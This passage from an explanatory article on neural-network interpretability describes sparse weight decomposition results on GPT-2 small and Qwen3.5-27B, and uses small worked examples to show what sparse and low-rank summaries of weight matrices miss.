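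Sparse models kept their advantage with each of the four language models used to write the programs, although the rates changed by up to 30 points. A program that identifies when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that most parameters of the sparse models have an explanation, but they count the 98–99% that are zero. By the strictest test, at least 85% of the nonzero weights are still unexplained.

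### Sparse parts in an existing model

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for sparse structure in models that others have trained. They approximate a weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each rank-one component of the product reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The number of components equals the smaller dimension of W, so the method restricts the number of connections, not the rank.

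The best A and B minimise the error in the layer's output on sample text, as data-aware truncation does. As in NMF, an algorithm improves A and B in turn and may not find the best pair.

Replacing one MLP output matrix W in GPT-2 small with factors that had half as many nonzero numbers as W raised the cross-entropy loss by 0.0009. Factors with a quarter as many raised it by 0.0083. The method needed only 16,384 tokens of text. In one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, neither reduction raised the loss measurably. These tests left most of the model intact, so they provide little evidence about how errors accumulate.

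Yan and colleagues then replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small with versions that had about 32% as many nonzero numbers. The cross-entropy was 3.90. Training the remaining numbers on more text reduced it to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model they had trained to be sparse from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights. They emphasise that their method used under 1% as much text as training that sparse model, but this excludes the text OpenAI had used to train GPT-2. The extra training rewarded correct predictions rather than agreement with GPT-2, so the final model may no longer compute its answers the way GPT-2 does.

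The share of squared weight was misleading here too. With a quarter as many nonzero numbers, factors fitted to the weights alone had a squared error equal to 13% of the squared weight. Factors fitted to the layer's outputs had a larger error, 17%, but predicted text better.

To test whether sparsity itself helps, Yan and colleagues compared their components with a complete SVD of the same matrix. The sparse components needed fewer connections to preserve performance on a task, partly because every SVD component has 3,840 connections, while the sparse ones average 1,536 at the first level and 768 at the second. Even 768 connections are too many to read at a glance. The researchers also acknowledge that a different starting point or sample of text could give different components.

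### What sparse and low-rank summaries miss

Whether it is better to keep the largest entries or the top SVD components depends on the matrix. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix that copies its inputs unchanged has only 1,000 nonzero entries, so keeping 0.1% of its entries reproduces it exactly. Its singular values are all equal, however, so ten SVD components hold just 1% of its squared weight. A matrix of the same size whose entries are all 0.01 has rank one, so a single SVD component reproduces it exactly, but keeping 1% of its entries keeps only 1% of its squared weight.

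A summary that keeps only the strongest connections misses weak ones that act together. Suppose an output has one connection of strength 1 and 1,000 of strength 0.01. The strongest accounts for 91% of the squared weight, but when every input is 1, the full output is 11, while the strongest connection alone gives 1. A list of the strongest connections would also hide the pattern in the modular-addition network, where ten waves account for almost all of the map from neurons to answers, because each wave has a nonzero value for nearly every answer.

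A low-rank summary misses connections that are specific to one input and one output, and it can add connections that don't exist. Keeping the three largest entries of the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) reproduces it exactly, including the zero, which the strongest SVD component replaces with 1.5.

Changing the features used to describe a matrix can also change its sparsity without changing its rank. A two-by-two matrix with a single 1 and three zeros has rank one. If we rotate the directions used to describe both its inputs and its outputs by 45 degrees, all four entries have a size of ½, but the rank is still one. A researcher who fails to find a sparse summary may therefore just be using the wrong features.

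In Turner and colleagues' model, the table of direct connections from tokens and positions to logits has about 21 million entries. Every connection passes through 256 numbers, so 256 components reproduce the table exactly with 2.4 million numbers. But they reproduce the useless connection from "IN" to "utions" as accurately as the useful one from "IN" to "E". The researchers had to run the model on hundreds of millions of tokens to tell the two apart.
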